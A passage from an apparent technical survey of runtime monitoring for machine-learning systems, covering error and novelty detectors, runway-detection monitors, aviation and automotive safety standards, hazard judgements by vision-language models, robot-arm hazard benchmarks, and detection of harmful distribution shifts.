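Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding in standard 32-bit arithmetic makes the MSP look worse than it is. When one logit exceeds the others by more than about 17, the largest probability is so close to 1 that it rounds to exactly 1, and all such images tie in the ranking. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this happened on 82% of images. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.859 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.949 in 64-bit, a larger difference than many published improvements over the MSP.

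*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that the AURC gives confident errors too much weight. With N images ranked from most to least confident, an error at position j adds (1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/N) / N to the AURC. Among 10,000 images, an error on the top-ranked image counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle of the ranking. A very confident error does get past every threshold, but a single image probably shouldn't decide which detector is better.

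The proposed replacement, the AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by all inputs instead of by the accepted ones, which reduces that factor of 14 to 2. If a is the classifier's accuracy and A the AUROC for errors, then

AUGRC = (1 − A) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

Under AUGRC, better ranking can make up for lower accuracy. A classifier with 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.0060. If a new method lowers accuracy to 94%, the AUROC must rise to about 0.926 to keep the same AUGRC.

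### Reasons to keep looking for novelty

Sinha and colleagues distinguish distribution shift, which concerns whole populations, from functional uncertainty, which concerns when and where one can trust a particular model's individual predictions. They call this the model's domain of competence. An input can fall outside that domain even when the distribution hasn't shifted, because a finite training set contains few examples of anything rare.

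Competence is broader than model scope because it depends on how the system uses the prediction. Sinha and colleagues suggest that one could measure it by how well the drone lands. By that standard, a wrong label need not count as a failure if it makes no difference to the landing.

They still treat anomaly detection as one way to estimate a model's competence. Inputs unlike the training data are a major source of uncertainty, and the model's own confidence is least reliable on them. A monitor based only on confidence may therefore fail when conditions change and the model's error rate is likely to rise.

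Novelty also matters for learning. Sinha and colleagues describe a cycle in which engineers deploy a robot, evaluate it and retrain it on what it encountered. Suppose a wildlife classifier has low confidence on a blurred photograph of a familiar deer and on a clear photograph of a species not on its list. It is likely to be wrong about both, so a failure detector need not distinguish them. But engineers would address the first with a better picture or more deer in the training set, and the second by adding a label. Engineers looking for new classes should also want to see the new species when the classifier labels it a deer with high confidence.

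Nobody knows the correct answer when the model is in use. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* calls the definition of model scope "purely theoretical", since applying it would require the true answer for every possible input. Guérin and colleagues consider errors the easier target to evaluate because researchers have labelled test sets. Both points are right. Before deployment, a team can measure how many errors its monitor catches, but only on the kinds of input it collected and labelled.

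If a failure detector catches 80% of a model's errors on clear days, that rate is little evidence of how many it will catch in fog. A novelty detector can't measure how many errors the failure detector now misses, but it can signal, without labels, that the 80% figure no longer applies. This seems to be the best argument for running the two together, even if the failure detector performed better in tests.

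### Finding a runway from the air

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tried such a combination on a system that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The paper distinguishes between the approved operating conditions, the training distribution and the model's scope. An aircraft can leave the approved conditions or meet an unfamiliar scene within them, and the model can also fail on a familiar kind of scene.

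The paper also classifies monitors by the data they use. If a monitor uses only the image or other sensor data, its alarm is about the input. If it uses the model's features or outputs, an alarm could result from a strange input or from the model processing an ordinary one incorrectly, so the paper counts it as a model-scope monitor. By this rule, the MSP, the energy score and the feature-based Mahalanobis distance are model-scope monitors, although most papers call them OOD detectors.

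The researchers trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. They had first removed the 36% of the original images that fell outside the approved conditions. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, and an image counted as an error if the model missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately, or marked something that was not a runway. They built three monitors:

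- The conditions monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle against an approved cone. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees.
- The image monitor measures brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. It rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
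- The feature monitor is a version of Outside-the-Box. It draws boxes around the model's internal values for correct detections in the training set, and rejects detections whose values fall outside them.

The published results give each outcome as a share of all images. Converting them into rates makes the monitors easier to compare.

| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
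|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Feature | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| Conditions and feature | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The paper gives weak evidence for its conclusion that the monitors complement each other. Together they catch nearly as many errors as the sum of what each catches alone, but the same would be true of monitors that rejected images at random, since they would mostly reject different images. The conditions and image monitors did barely better than random rejection on this test set. With all three monitors in use, the system rejected 41% of the images and answered 17.7% of the rest incorrectly.

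The model was almost as accurate outside the approved cone as inside it, so the cone didn't mark the limits of the model's competence here. Rejecting those images may still be justified, because the approval covers only the stated conditions.

A second test added brightness, blur, fog or noise to the images. These changes didn't affect the aircraft's recorded position, so the conditions monitor couldn't respond to them, and the researchers compared the other two monitors. Each monitor's cells give the share of errors it caught, then the share of correct answers it rejected.

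| Images | Model's error rate | Image monitor | Feature monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Slightly brightened | 28% | 85% / 80% | 23% / 12% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium noise | 60% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 37% |

Within each row, the image monitor rejected correct and incorrect answers at nearly the same rate, because it detects fog rather than errors. In heavy fog it caught almost every error by rejecting almost every image, although the model still got 71% of the images right.

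The feature monitor was more selective on most images but failed on noisy ones, where it rejected correct answers far more often than errors. It checks only the boxes that the model draws, so it may have nothing to check if noise makes the model miss the runway altogether. That would explain the result.

The image monitor scores much better on a mixture of conditions. If half the images are ordinary and half have medium noise, it catches 80% of all errors and rejects 46% of correct answers, while the feature monitor catches 10% and rejects 18%. A novelty detector can therefore be useful when new conditions make the model unreliable, even if it can't identify which individual answers are wrong. The paper argues that a high rejection rate is acceptable for images in such conditions because they are rare, but concludes that current monitors reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical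 systems.

### Checking the features that support an answer

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* examines the internal features of a vision transformer that locates the four corners of a runway, from which another program can calculate the aircraft's position. The researchers wrote each of the model's feature vectors as a combination of a few directions, which they call atoms, from a dictionary of 512. Ideally, each atom represents something recognisable, such as a runway edge or a type of haze.

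The images came from two simulators and two sources of satellite pictures. If an atom was active about equally often in all four, the researchers called it contentful, because it probably responded to something all runways share. If it was active mainly in one or two, they called it stylistic. Contentful atoms accounted for about 82% of the influence on the model's output.

The monitor then estimates the probability that an image is in scope from the atoms that are active:

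P(in scope) = σ(b + Σ_j β_j a_j)

Here a_j is 1 if atom j is active and 0 otherwise, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) turns any number into a probability. Because b must be zero or negative and every β_j must be zero or positive, the monitor rejects an image unless enough useful atoms are active. For example, if b = −2 and two atoms each have a weight of 1.5, the probability is about 0.12 when neither is active and about 0.73 when both are.

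The monitor used 34 of the 512 atoms, mostly contentful ones, and had an AUROC of 0.96. But the out-of-scope images in this test were crops of the same pictures that left all four runway corners outside the frame. The test therefore shows that the features can be used to detect whether a runway is in view, which is much easier than detecting whether the model has located it accurately.

An error above two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres. Among images with a runway in view, the median error was 1.9 pixels, so nearly half of these supposedly in-scope images had average errors near or above two pixels. The test doesn't measure whether the monitor would flag any of them.

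Another result suggests that using the right kind of feature doesn't ensure accuracy. A second version of the model, trained without pretraining, relied on contentful atoms almost as much, at 80%, and had a median error of 3.2 pixels. According to the paper, reliance on content can't explain the difference in error between the two versions. The paper also warns that if all four image sources share an irrelevant property, such as clear skies, the method will wrongly treat it as content.

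### European aviation guidance

Both landing papers respond to guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning covers Level 1 systems, which enhance human capabilities, and a second level. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, the guidance lists three things to monitor during operation: the model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation.

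The guidance relies heavily on the operational design domain, which in the runway experiment was the set of approved operating conditions. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) states that developers must demonstrate complete coverage of this domain, with no critical gaps. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) summarises the certification guidance as requiring supervision of environmental conditions during operation and a check that operating conditions match the training distribution.

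As these papers describe it, the guidance calls for monitoring things that an aircraft can observe in flight. An aircraft can't observe model scope in Guérin and colleagues' sense, because that would require the runway's true position in each image. The runway experiment shows that monitoring substitutes can miss errors, since the model can be wrong on an image that satisfies the approved conditions and resembles the training data.

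*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that the guidance offers only limited help with translating assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the learned part. In the landing dataset, for example, more than a third of the training images fell outside the conditions the researchers had specified.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal was open for comment for three months, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as the first step in making the rules.

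## Telling a hazard from a harmless oddity

A monitor that caught every wrong output would still raise alarms for harmless errors and miss harmful actions that follow from correct labels. Suppose the invented car is travelling at 72 km/h and its classifier labels a broken-down car ahead as background. The planner drives past safely if the broken-down car is in the next lane, but drives straight at it if it is in the planner's own lane. The image patch and the wrong label can be the same in both cases.

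Harm also depends on whether the system can correct its error in time. Suppose a vehicle approaches a broken-down car at 20 metres per second, and the planner brakes at 5 metres per second squared once the label changes to "car". Stopping takes 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the label changes at 60 metres, the vehicle stops with 20 metres to spare. If it changes at 30 metres, the vehicle hits the broken-down car at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = 10 metres per second. The severity of that collision depends on who is exposed, for instance whether someone is standing behind the broken-down car.

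Correct labels can also lead to harm, as with the car that came the wrong way down the lane, and in such cases an error detector has no error to flag.

The average size of an error is also a poor guide to danger. *When and How Severely* (2026) tests driving models with disturbed sensor data. It points out that two kinds of disturbance can cause the same average error in the planned path but carry different risks when one causes mostly mild failures and the other mostly severe ones.

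### Unsafe behaviour without a fault

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers vehicles that behave dangerously even though every part works as designed. An older series of standards, ISO 26262, covers faults in components. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an automatic brake that reacts to pedestrians, notes that a system can meet ISO 26262 and still be hazardous because it perceives its surroundings poorly.

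In the newer standard, the underlying weakness is a functional insufficiency, either an incomplete specification or a technical limitation. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the weakness may produce hazardous behaviour only in specific circumstances, called a triggering condition. The insufficiency in the Tesla that stopped for a billboard was that its system treated a pictured stop sign as real, and the billboard was the triggering condition.

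The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. These areas are easy to confuse with the division into ID and OOD. The table gives an invented example of each area.

| Scene | Training data | Area in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| The road is dry and empty. | ID | 1: known, not hazardous |
| A cyclist rides through sleet at night. The engineers have listed sleet as dangerous but have no images of it. | OOD | 2: known, hazardous |
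| The sun is low at a junction. The training set has such images, but nobody has noticed that the classifier misses pedestrians in them. | ID | 3: unknown, hazardous |
| A carnival float passes in the next lane. Nobody has thought of this, and the car passes it safely. | OOD | 4: unknown, not hazardous |

A situation is "known" if the developers have identified it, and "ID" if its data came from the training distribution. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) conflates the two by giving samples outside the training distribution as its example of unknown unsafe situations. This example fits some of area 3 but leaves out the junction with the low sun, and an OOD detector would flag the float even though it is harmless.

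A scenario also moves between areas for different reasons than it moves between OOD and ID. According to *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), identifying a hazard moves it from area 3 to area 2, and mitigating it moves it to area 1. A rule against driving in sleet could make the second scene safe without adding images to the training set. Adding a thousand images of sleet would make the scene ID, but the classifier might still miss the cyclist.

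*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) stresses that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One common scenario can be riskier than a thousand rare ones. Developers have to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. For instance, if a fleet drives a million kilometres without a hazardous event, and such events occur independently at a constant rate, that rate is below about 3 per million kilometres with 95% confidence. The calculation doesn't require a description of the unknown scenarios, but it applies only to the roads and software version tested.

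### Asking about oddity and danger separately

A detector of unusual scenes might help developers search for scenes in area 3, but someone would then have to separate the dangerous scenes from the merely strange ones. In *Hazard or Anomaly?*, Indukuri and colleagues tested whether vision-language models can do this.

They argue that the usual question, whether a scene is safe or unsafe, doesn't reveal why a model gave its answer. Suppose one model flags only danger and another flags only oddity. On a test set of ordinary safe scenes and strange dangerous ones, both models get every answer right. If the set also includes strange safe scenes and ordinary dangerous ones, with all four kinds equally common, the first model still scores 100% but the second scores 50%. The 610-image set contains all four kinds for this reason.

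The researchers had generated its images from text descriptions of pictures in public datasets, which covered construction sites, natural disasters and weapons, among other things. They tested the models on equal numbers of images from each of the four classes. The prompt defined hazard and anomaly much as the researchers had for the labels, but also counted significant danger to property as a hazard. Each model had to assign the two labels independently and briefly justify its answer.

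The six models were GPT-4.1, two of Google's Gemini models and three from the French company Mistral. The researchers compared three ways of prompting them:

- Zero-shot prompting gives the definitions and asks the model to look for sources of harm and for irregularities.
- Few-shot prompting adds four example images with model answers, one from each class.
- Chain-of-thought prompting has the model look for hazards, then for anomalies, and only then give its final answer.

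The published results give precision and recall, which is the share of hazards caught. Because half the images in the balanced set are hazardous, the share of non-hazardous images that a model flagged is

recall × (1 − precision) / precision

Each cell in the table gives the share of hazardous images flagged, then the approximate share of non-hazardous images flagged. With chain-of-thought prompting, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave too many invalid answers for a fair comparison.

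| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 94% / 63% | 79% / 26% | 98% / 63% |
| Ministral 14B | 93% / 44% | 83% / 28% | 99% / 66% |
| Mistral Large | 94% / 58% | 80% / 23% | 97% / 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% / 45% | 88% / 19% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% / 27% | 88% / 19% | 96% / 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% / 43% | 90% / 23% | 97% / 40% |

Asking the models to reason step by step made them catch nearly every hazard, but they also flagged between a third and two-thirds of the images with no hazard. Giving the models examples reduced the false alarms but usually made them miss more hazards.

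Indukuri and colleagues summarise these results with F1 scores, which reached 0.85 for hazards and 0.74 for anomalies. The anomaly score is only modestly above the 0.67 that a program would get on a balanced set by always answering "yes". With few-shot prompting, Gemini 3 Flash caught 79% of the anomalies but also flagged about 41% of the images without any.

They also report the Hamming loss, which here is the share of all yes-or-no labels that a model gets wrong. The lowest was 0.23, for Gemini 3 Flash with examples. It averages error rates of about 16% on hazards and about 31% on anomalies, so at least 31% of the images received a wrong label.

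The researchers' conclusion that models often mistake oddity for danger is plausible, but the precision and recall figures don't establish it, because they don't separate false alarms on strange images from those on ordinary ones. GPT-4.1's 43% could come mostly from the strange images or equally from both kinds.

In another version of the test, the models received paragraph-long descriptions written by Gemini 3 Flash instead of the images. This usually made the results worse, especially for anomalies, although the researchers had expected it to help. With zero-shot prompting, GPT-4.1's recall fell from 70% to 52% for anomalies, but only from 95% to 91% for hazards. The researchers suspect the descriptions left out necessary context. A writer who doesn't know what the description is for may well mention a knife but not that it is in an odd place.

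They then used VERI, an older set with 100 dangerous and 100 safe images, and counted an answer of "anomalous only" as safe. Their zero-shot prompt was significantly more accurate than the original study's safe-or-dangerous prompt (p = 0.0022). They suggest that considering four classes may help a model reason even when the final answer is binary. But the prompts also differed in their definitions and instructions, and few-shot prompting did poorly on VERI even though it used the same four classes. In one typical false alarm, a model mistook the ketchup covering a person for blood.

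The study used only about 100 images per class, labelled by a few non-experts. Real scenes are probably harder, because the dataset leaves out disputed images.

### Comparing the scene with the car's action

The labels in that study belong to a scene, but the same scene can be safe or dangerous depending on what a vehicle does in it. Driving past a billboard with a stop sign on it is fine, and braking for it on a freeway is not. Adejumo and colleagues therefore label pairs of a scene and an action. Their monitor works in two stages:

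1. A vision-language model watches a short part of the video that ends before the decisive action. It chooses what a good driver would do next: continue, slow, stop or wait. The prompt tells it to distinguish physical hazards from pictures of them.
2. The model then receives a sentence describing how the car actually moved, such as that it slowed from 45 mph to a complete stop. It compares this with its earlier answer using a fixed rule.

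| What the scene requires | Motion that counts as normal |
|---|---|
| Continue | continued or slowed |
| Slow | continued or slowed |
| Stop | stopped or waited |
| Wait | waited |

In the billboard example, the model output "continue" but the car stopped, so the monitor raised an alarm. If a charged fire hose lies across the lane, the correct output is "stop", and the monitor raises an alarm if the car continues. The rule accepts the same motions for "continue" and "slow", so the monitor can't flag a car that fails to slow down where it should.

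The researchers wrote 112 scenarios, each with an appropriate and an inappropriate action, and based 42 of them on documented incidents. They generated videos of some of these with NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 and estimated the car's motion from the images. The main test used 235 clips from 15 groups of similar scenarios. For comparison, the same vision-language model judged the whole video in one step, without the motion description or the rule.

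| | One step, video only | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate actions caught | 59 of 110 | 85 of 110 |
| Appropriate actions flagged | 9 of 125 | 15 of 125 |
| All clips judged correctly | 74.5% | 83.0% |

When the expectation was right, the second stage, the comparison, was correct in 180 of 181 clips. This isn't surprising, since the rule determines the answer once one knows the expected action and the type of motion, and a few lines of ordinary code could apply it. Turning the motion into a sentence mattered more. On a smaller set, a model given the rule was 67.5% accurate when the motion was a list of speeds and headings, and 83.8% accurate when it was a sentence.

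The remaining difficulty is deciding how to respond to an unusual scene. The monitor caught most of the needless reactions but fewer than half of the cases in which the car ignored a real hazard. The missed hazards matter more for safety, because driving over a charged fire hose is usually worse than braking for a picture.

Adejumo and colleagues acknowledge that the test can establish little. All the videos are synthetic, and the estimated speeds are only good enough to tell broad types of motion apart. They chose the wording of the warning about pictures by trying more than 30 versions on the same 235 clips. The two methods also differ in several ways, so comparing them can't isolate the benefit of considering the action. New scenarios may be harder still. A fine-tuned version judged 93.6% of clips correctly when its training included other clips of the same scenarios, but only about 73%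 when it did not.

The monitor is also far too slow to intervene. In the version with hand-marked decision times, the median clip took 46.9 seconds to process on a data-centre processor, while most clips last 5 seconds. The monitor also judges an action only after the car has taken it. Checking the planner's intended path instead would leave time to prevent the action, but the researchers have not tested this.

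An inappropriate action is closer to harm than an odd image is, but it doesn't always cause harm. For example, a car that brakes for a billboard on an empty road acts inappropriately but harms nobody.

### One movement, two consequences

A robot can also cause harm by carrying out an instruction perfectly. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied this with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements of a robot arm.

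They built pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movement but differ in meaning. In one pair, the arm puts a power bank on either a tray or a stove. In another, it inserts an object into either a harmless slot or an electrical outlet. The full collection has 51 risky tasks in seven categories, including fire, food, privacy and damage to property.

The pairs address a weakness of ordinary safety tests, in which an incompetent robot looks safe. A robot that can't grip a knife will never hand one to a baby. If a robot hands the baby a toy but not a knife, there is better reason to think it is responding to the danger.

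A robot that doesn't complete a dangerous task may simply have failed at it, for example by dropping the knife. Chen and colleagues therefore recorded separately whether the robot approached the relevant object, reached the point where harm was imminent, and completed the task. On the outlet task, NORA completed the dangerous insertion slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%), but it reached the point where harm was imminent more often (62% against 46%). Its completion rate was lower because it failed more often at the insertion itself, not because it avoided the hazard.

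The researchers trained four models on safe tasks only. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the matching dangerous tasks. By the end of training, the model π₀ completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones in simulation. One would expect this from models that had learned to follow instructions and had never seen an example of refusing one.

They repeated the test with π₀ on a real robot arm, using harmless substitutes and a soft mannequin in place of a baby. They also trained a second version on additional examples in which the arm approaches the work area and then withdraws. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot completed the task.

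| Task | Safe | Safe, after refusal training | Dangerous | Dangerous, after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand something to a baby | 89% | 83% | 82% | 0% |
| Insert into an outlet | 33% | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 55% | 33% | 0% |
| Mix cleaners | 29% | 31% | 17% | 1% |
| Discard valuables | 42% | 35% | 41% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 47.4% | 39.6% | 0.4% |

Refusal training nearly eliminated the dangerous actions and barely affected the safe ones. Chen and colleagues are still cautious about it. In simulation, the remaining failures occurred mostly in pairs that look and sound alike, including handing things to a baby, which suggests that the model learned surface cues for refusal rather than what makes an action dangerous.

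They also tried leaving the robot model unchanged and having a separate vision-language model stop dangerous actions. Given both the image and the instruction, the larger of the two they tried caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but it also stopped 33% of the safe tasks in the fire category. It caught none of the property hazards, such as a wallet in a bin, which could harm only the wallet's owner and involves no physically threatening movement or object.

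The pairs separate danger from skill but not from novelty. The models had trained on the safe tasks but not the dangerous ones, so a novelty detector might distinguish the two tasks in each pair by novelty alone. Testing this would require safe tasks that are as new to the robot as the dangerous ones.

### Shifts that raise the error rate

Someone who runs a model for months has to judge whether gradual changes in its inputs matter, as well as whether a single scene or action is dangerous. Many statistical tests can detect that a distribution has changed, but the change may be harmless or even helpful. In an example from *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a model predicts income from 1994 US census records. Its accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points when the reference data came from men and the new data from women. An alarm for that shift would correctly indicate that the data had changed, but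 it wouldn't help someone who wanted to know whether the model had become less accurate.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed testing the model's performance instead. They define risk as the model's average loss, for instance its error rate. Let R_S be its risk on the original data, R_T its risk on the new data, and ε an increase that the user is willing to tolerate. The test should raise an alarm only if

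R_T > R_S + ε

Neither risk is known exactly, so the method computes an upper bound U_S on the original risk from labelled examples, and a lower bound L_t on the new risk from the first t new examples. It raises an alarm when

L_t > U_S + ε

Suppose a model's error rate on the original data is at most 8%, and its users tolerate an increase of 5 percentage points. The alarm threshold is then 13%. After 200 new examples, the observed error rate might be 16% with a lower bound of 10%, so the method does not raise an alarm. If the observed rate is still 16% after 2,000 examples, the lower bound might be 14%, which is above the threshold, so the method raises an alarm.

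Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, which keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit. An ordinary bound is valid for only one check, so checking it after every new example gives it many chances to be wrong. When they simulated continuous checking with a standard bound set to fail 10% of the time, its false alarm rate quickly exceeded 10%.

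One experiment used a small network trained on clean handwritten digits. The researchers fed it batches of 50 digits, either clean or altered, and tested whether its error rate had risen by more than 10 percentage points, repeating each test 50 times. The only consistently harmful change was moving the digit within the image, which a person would hardly notice. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag line across them was not consistently harmful, even though these digits look the most damaged. In a similar test with photographs, fog was consistently harmful only at the highest of three levels.

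When the new distribution keeps changing, R_T becomes the average risk since monitoring began, which can delay an alarm. If a model makes errors on 5% of its first 1,000 inputs and on 25% of later ones, its average error rate passes 10% only after another 334 inputs, even if the monitor detects every error. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) instead gives a method for detecting the change itself, whose expected delay is shorter when the shift is more harmful.

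How well the method measures harm depends on the loss that the user chooses. The method allows any loss with a fixed maximum, so engineers could count a missed pedestrian as 1 and a boat labelled as a truck as 0.01. But a loss computed from labels alone gives the broken-down car the same value in either lane. Rare dangers can also have little effect on the average loss. If missed pedestrians increase from 1 to 10 per 100,000 images, the danger grows tenfold, but the average loss rises by less than 0.0001. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a test for relative increases, which suits such cases better but would need a very large number of labelled images.

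### Detecting harmful shifts with few or no labels

The method needs the correct answers for new inputs, at least after a delay. A bank that predicts whether borrowers will repay may have to wait years to find out. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues replaced the true errors with estimates from a second model, which they trained to predict the size of the first model's error on each input.

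Such estimates are often poor. In their tests on tables of house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health data, the estimator explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the true errors. They therefore use the estimates only to flag inputs likely to have a high error. They use labelled data to choose a threshold above which most inputs really do have a high error, then track the share of new inputs above it and raise an alarm when that share has clearly risen.

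The limit on false alarms holds as long as the share of inputs the estimator flags despite their low true error does not increase. Nobody can check this assumption without labels. It would fail if fog made the estimator flag nearly every image while the model still got most of them right, as happened with the image monitor for runways.

They tested the method on US census data by training an income model for each state (and Puerto Rico) in 2014 and applying it to all the others from 2014 to 2018. It detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 records after the shift began, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracks the average estimated error detected only 1%. The assumption seems to have held well enough in this test, but the method still missed about half of the harmful shifts.

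Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, avoid the assumption by using a few true labels. They label all the inputs with a second model, estimate the deployed model's error rate from those labels, and use the true labels to correct the estimate. Suppose the second model's labels imply an error rate of 10% on the unlabelled inputs. On the inputs with true labels, they imply 9%, but the real rate is 14%. The corrected estimate is 10% + (14% − 9%) = 15%. This estimate is right on average even if the second model is bad, but it is less precise.

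In one experiment, researchers gradually added noise to a classifier's input images, with 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The true average risk passed the limit at step 600. Their method, which uses both kinds of image, raised an alarm at about step 760. The method that uses only the labelled images did so at about step 800, and a method that uses no labels raised no alarm during the test. The unlabelled images therefore brought the alarm forward by about 40 steps, but the classifier still ran for about 160 steps beyond the limit. The researchers accepted a false alarm probability of up to 25%, and a lower maximum would lengthen the delay.

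An alarm of this kind still doesn't show what went wrong, because the same shift can come from a change in the population or a fault in the software that prepares the data. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) distinguish these causes in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. They reproduce each change on older data with known labels to estimate how well the model now performs and how much repairing the fault would help.

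## Setting the alarm threshold and choosing the response

Engineers have to decide which of a monitor's scores raise an alarm and how the system responds. The AUROC doesn't help with either decision, because it summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, and a monitor in use has only one at a time.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* gives an example in which only the threshold changes. A ResNet classifies a mixture of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and images with small adversarial changes, and the Mahalanobis distance is used to flag its errors. The AUROC is 0.848 throughout.

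| Threshold | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Share of alarms that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97.1% | 45.1% | 42.1% |
| Middle | 87.9% | 28.7% | 50.7% |
| High | 61.3% | 15.7% | 56.8% |

The detector with the higher AUROC can also be the worse one at a given threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, compared detectors by AUROC and by their false positive rate when the threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalies. The same detector was best on both measures for eight of nine kinds of anomaly. For the ninth, the detector with the lower false positive rate had the lower AUROC.

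### What the engineers know about the threat

The researchers found all three thresholds in the table with the same search. They took images for which they knew the network's errors, tried every possible threshold, and kept the one that scored best on a chosen measure. They wanted to know how much the result depends on whether those images include the problem the monitor will later face.

The test resembled the one by Guérin and colleagues, with four of the same detectors on two networks and three datasets, which makes 24 monitors. Each monitor again faced nine threats: new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. For every monitor and threat, the researchers set the threshold on four collections of images:

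- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and examples of the coming threat
- ordinary images and examples of the other eight threats
- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats

Thresholds worked best when the images used to set them included both ordinary images and examples of the threat the detector would later face. This affects how one should read other results, because many studies tune their detectors on part of the test data, which relies on information that nobody has about an unforeseen problem.

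Preparing a monitor with examples of eight kinds of threat did not help it handle a ninth. With the better measure used for each collection of images, ordinary images alone gave a better balance between errors caught and correct answers accepted than ordinary images combined with the eight threats. Adding the ninth threat to the larger collection made no significant difference.

One suggested reason is that a mixture of threats includes heavily altered images that the network still gets right and barely altered ones that it gets wrong, so the scores of correct and wrong answers spread out and overlap. The high threshold in the table, which misses 39% of the errors, came from such a mixture.

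The choice of measure mattered as well. F1, which combines precision and recall, works badly when errors are common. Suppose 80% of the images in a collection are errors. A threshold that catches 80% of the errors and accepts 80% of the correct answers has an F1 of about 0.86. Rejecting every image has an F1 of 0.89, so the search prefers a useless monitor. This happened in 116 of 864 runs, until the researchers rebalanced the collections. They also tried the geometric mean,

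g-mean = √(share of errors caught × share of correct answers accepted)

which is 0.80 for the sensible threshold and 0 for rejecting everything.

For an unknown threat, the study recommends using ordinary images and the g-mean to set the threshold. This also gave a better balance than the convention of accepting 95% of correct answers, which catches fewer errors. The study compares ranks over 216 cases, so it shows which approach tends to do better but not by how much.

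### Limiting false alarms with normal data

A team without labelled errors can still limit false alarms by placing the threshold high among the scores of normal inputs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does this for robots, whose scores drift during a task. It sets the threshold at each moment to the average score of successful runs at that moment plus a margin, chosen so that at most a share α of new successful runs raises any false alarm. This guarantee requires new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that every ordering of the runs is equally likely.

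A threshold set from few calibration runs can also cause more false alarms than intended. Suppose a team has 20 successful runs with one score each and wants at most 5% false alarms. It has to use the highest of the 20 scores as its threshold. A new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the highest score is 1/21, or 4.8%. The 19th-lowest score has 95% of the runs at or below it, but a new run exceeds it in two of the 21 places, which gives a false alarm rate of 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) sets its threshold by the share of calibration runs at or below it, using a few tens of demonstrations, and therefore describes its stated rate as only indicative.

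Normal data can also change after calibration. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), thresholds set on training data produced 1.94 times the intended false positive rate on new in-distribution data, so a planned 5% would become almost 10%. None of these methods limits how many out-of-distribution inputs go undetected, so even a detector with random scores could satisfy the same guarantee.

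### When targets are rare

Whether 5% is a low false alarm rate depends on how common the targets are. Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 would lead to harm if the car did nothing unusual, and a detector catches 95% of such frames and flags 5% of the others. In 10,000 frames it raises 0.95 correct alarms on average and about 500 false ones, so roughly 1 alarm in 530 is correct.

In general, if π is the share of frames that are targets,

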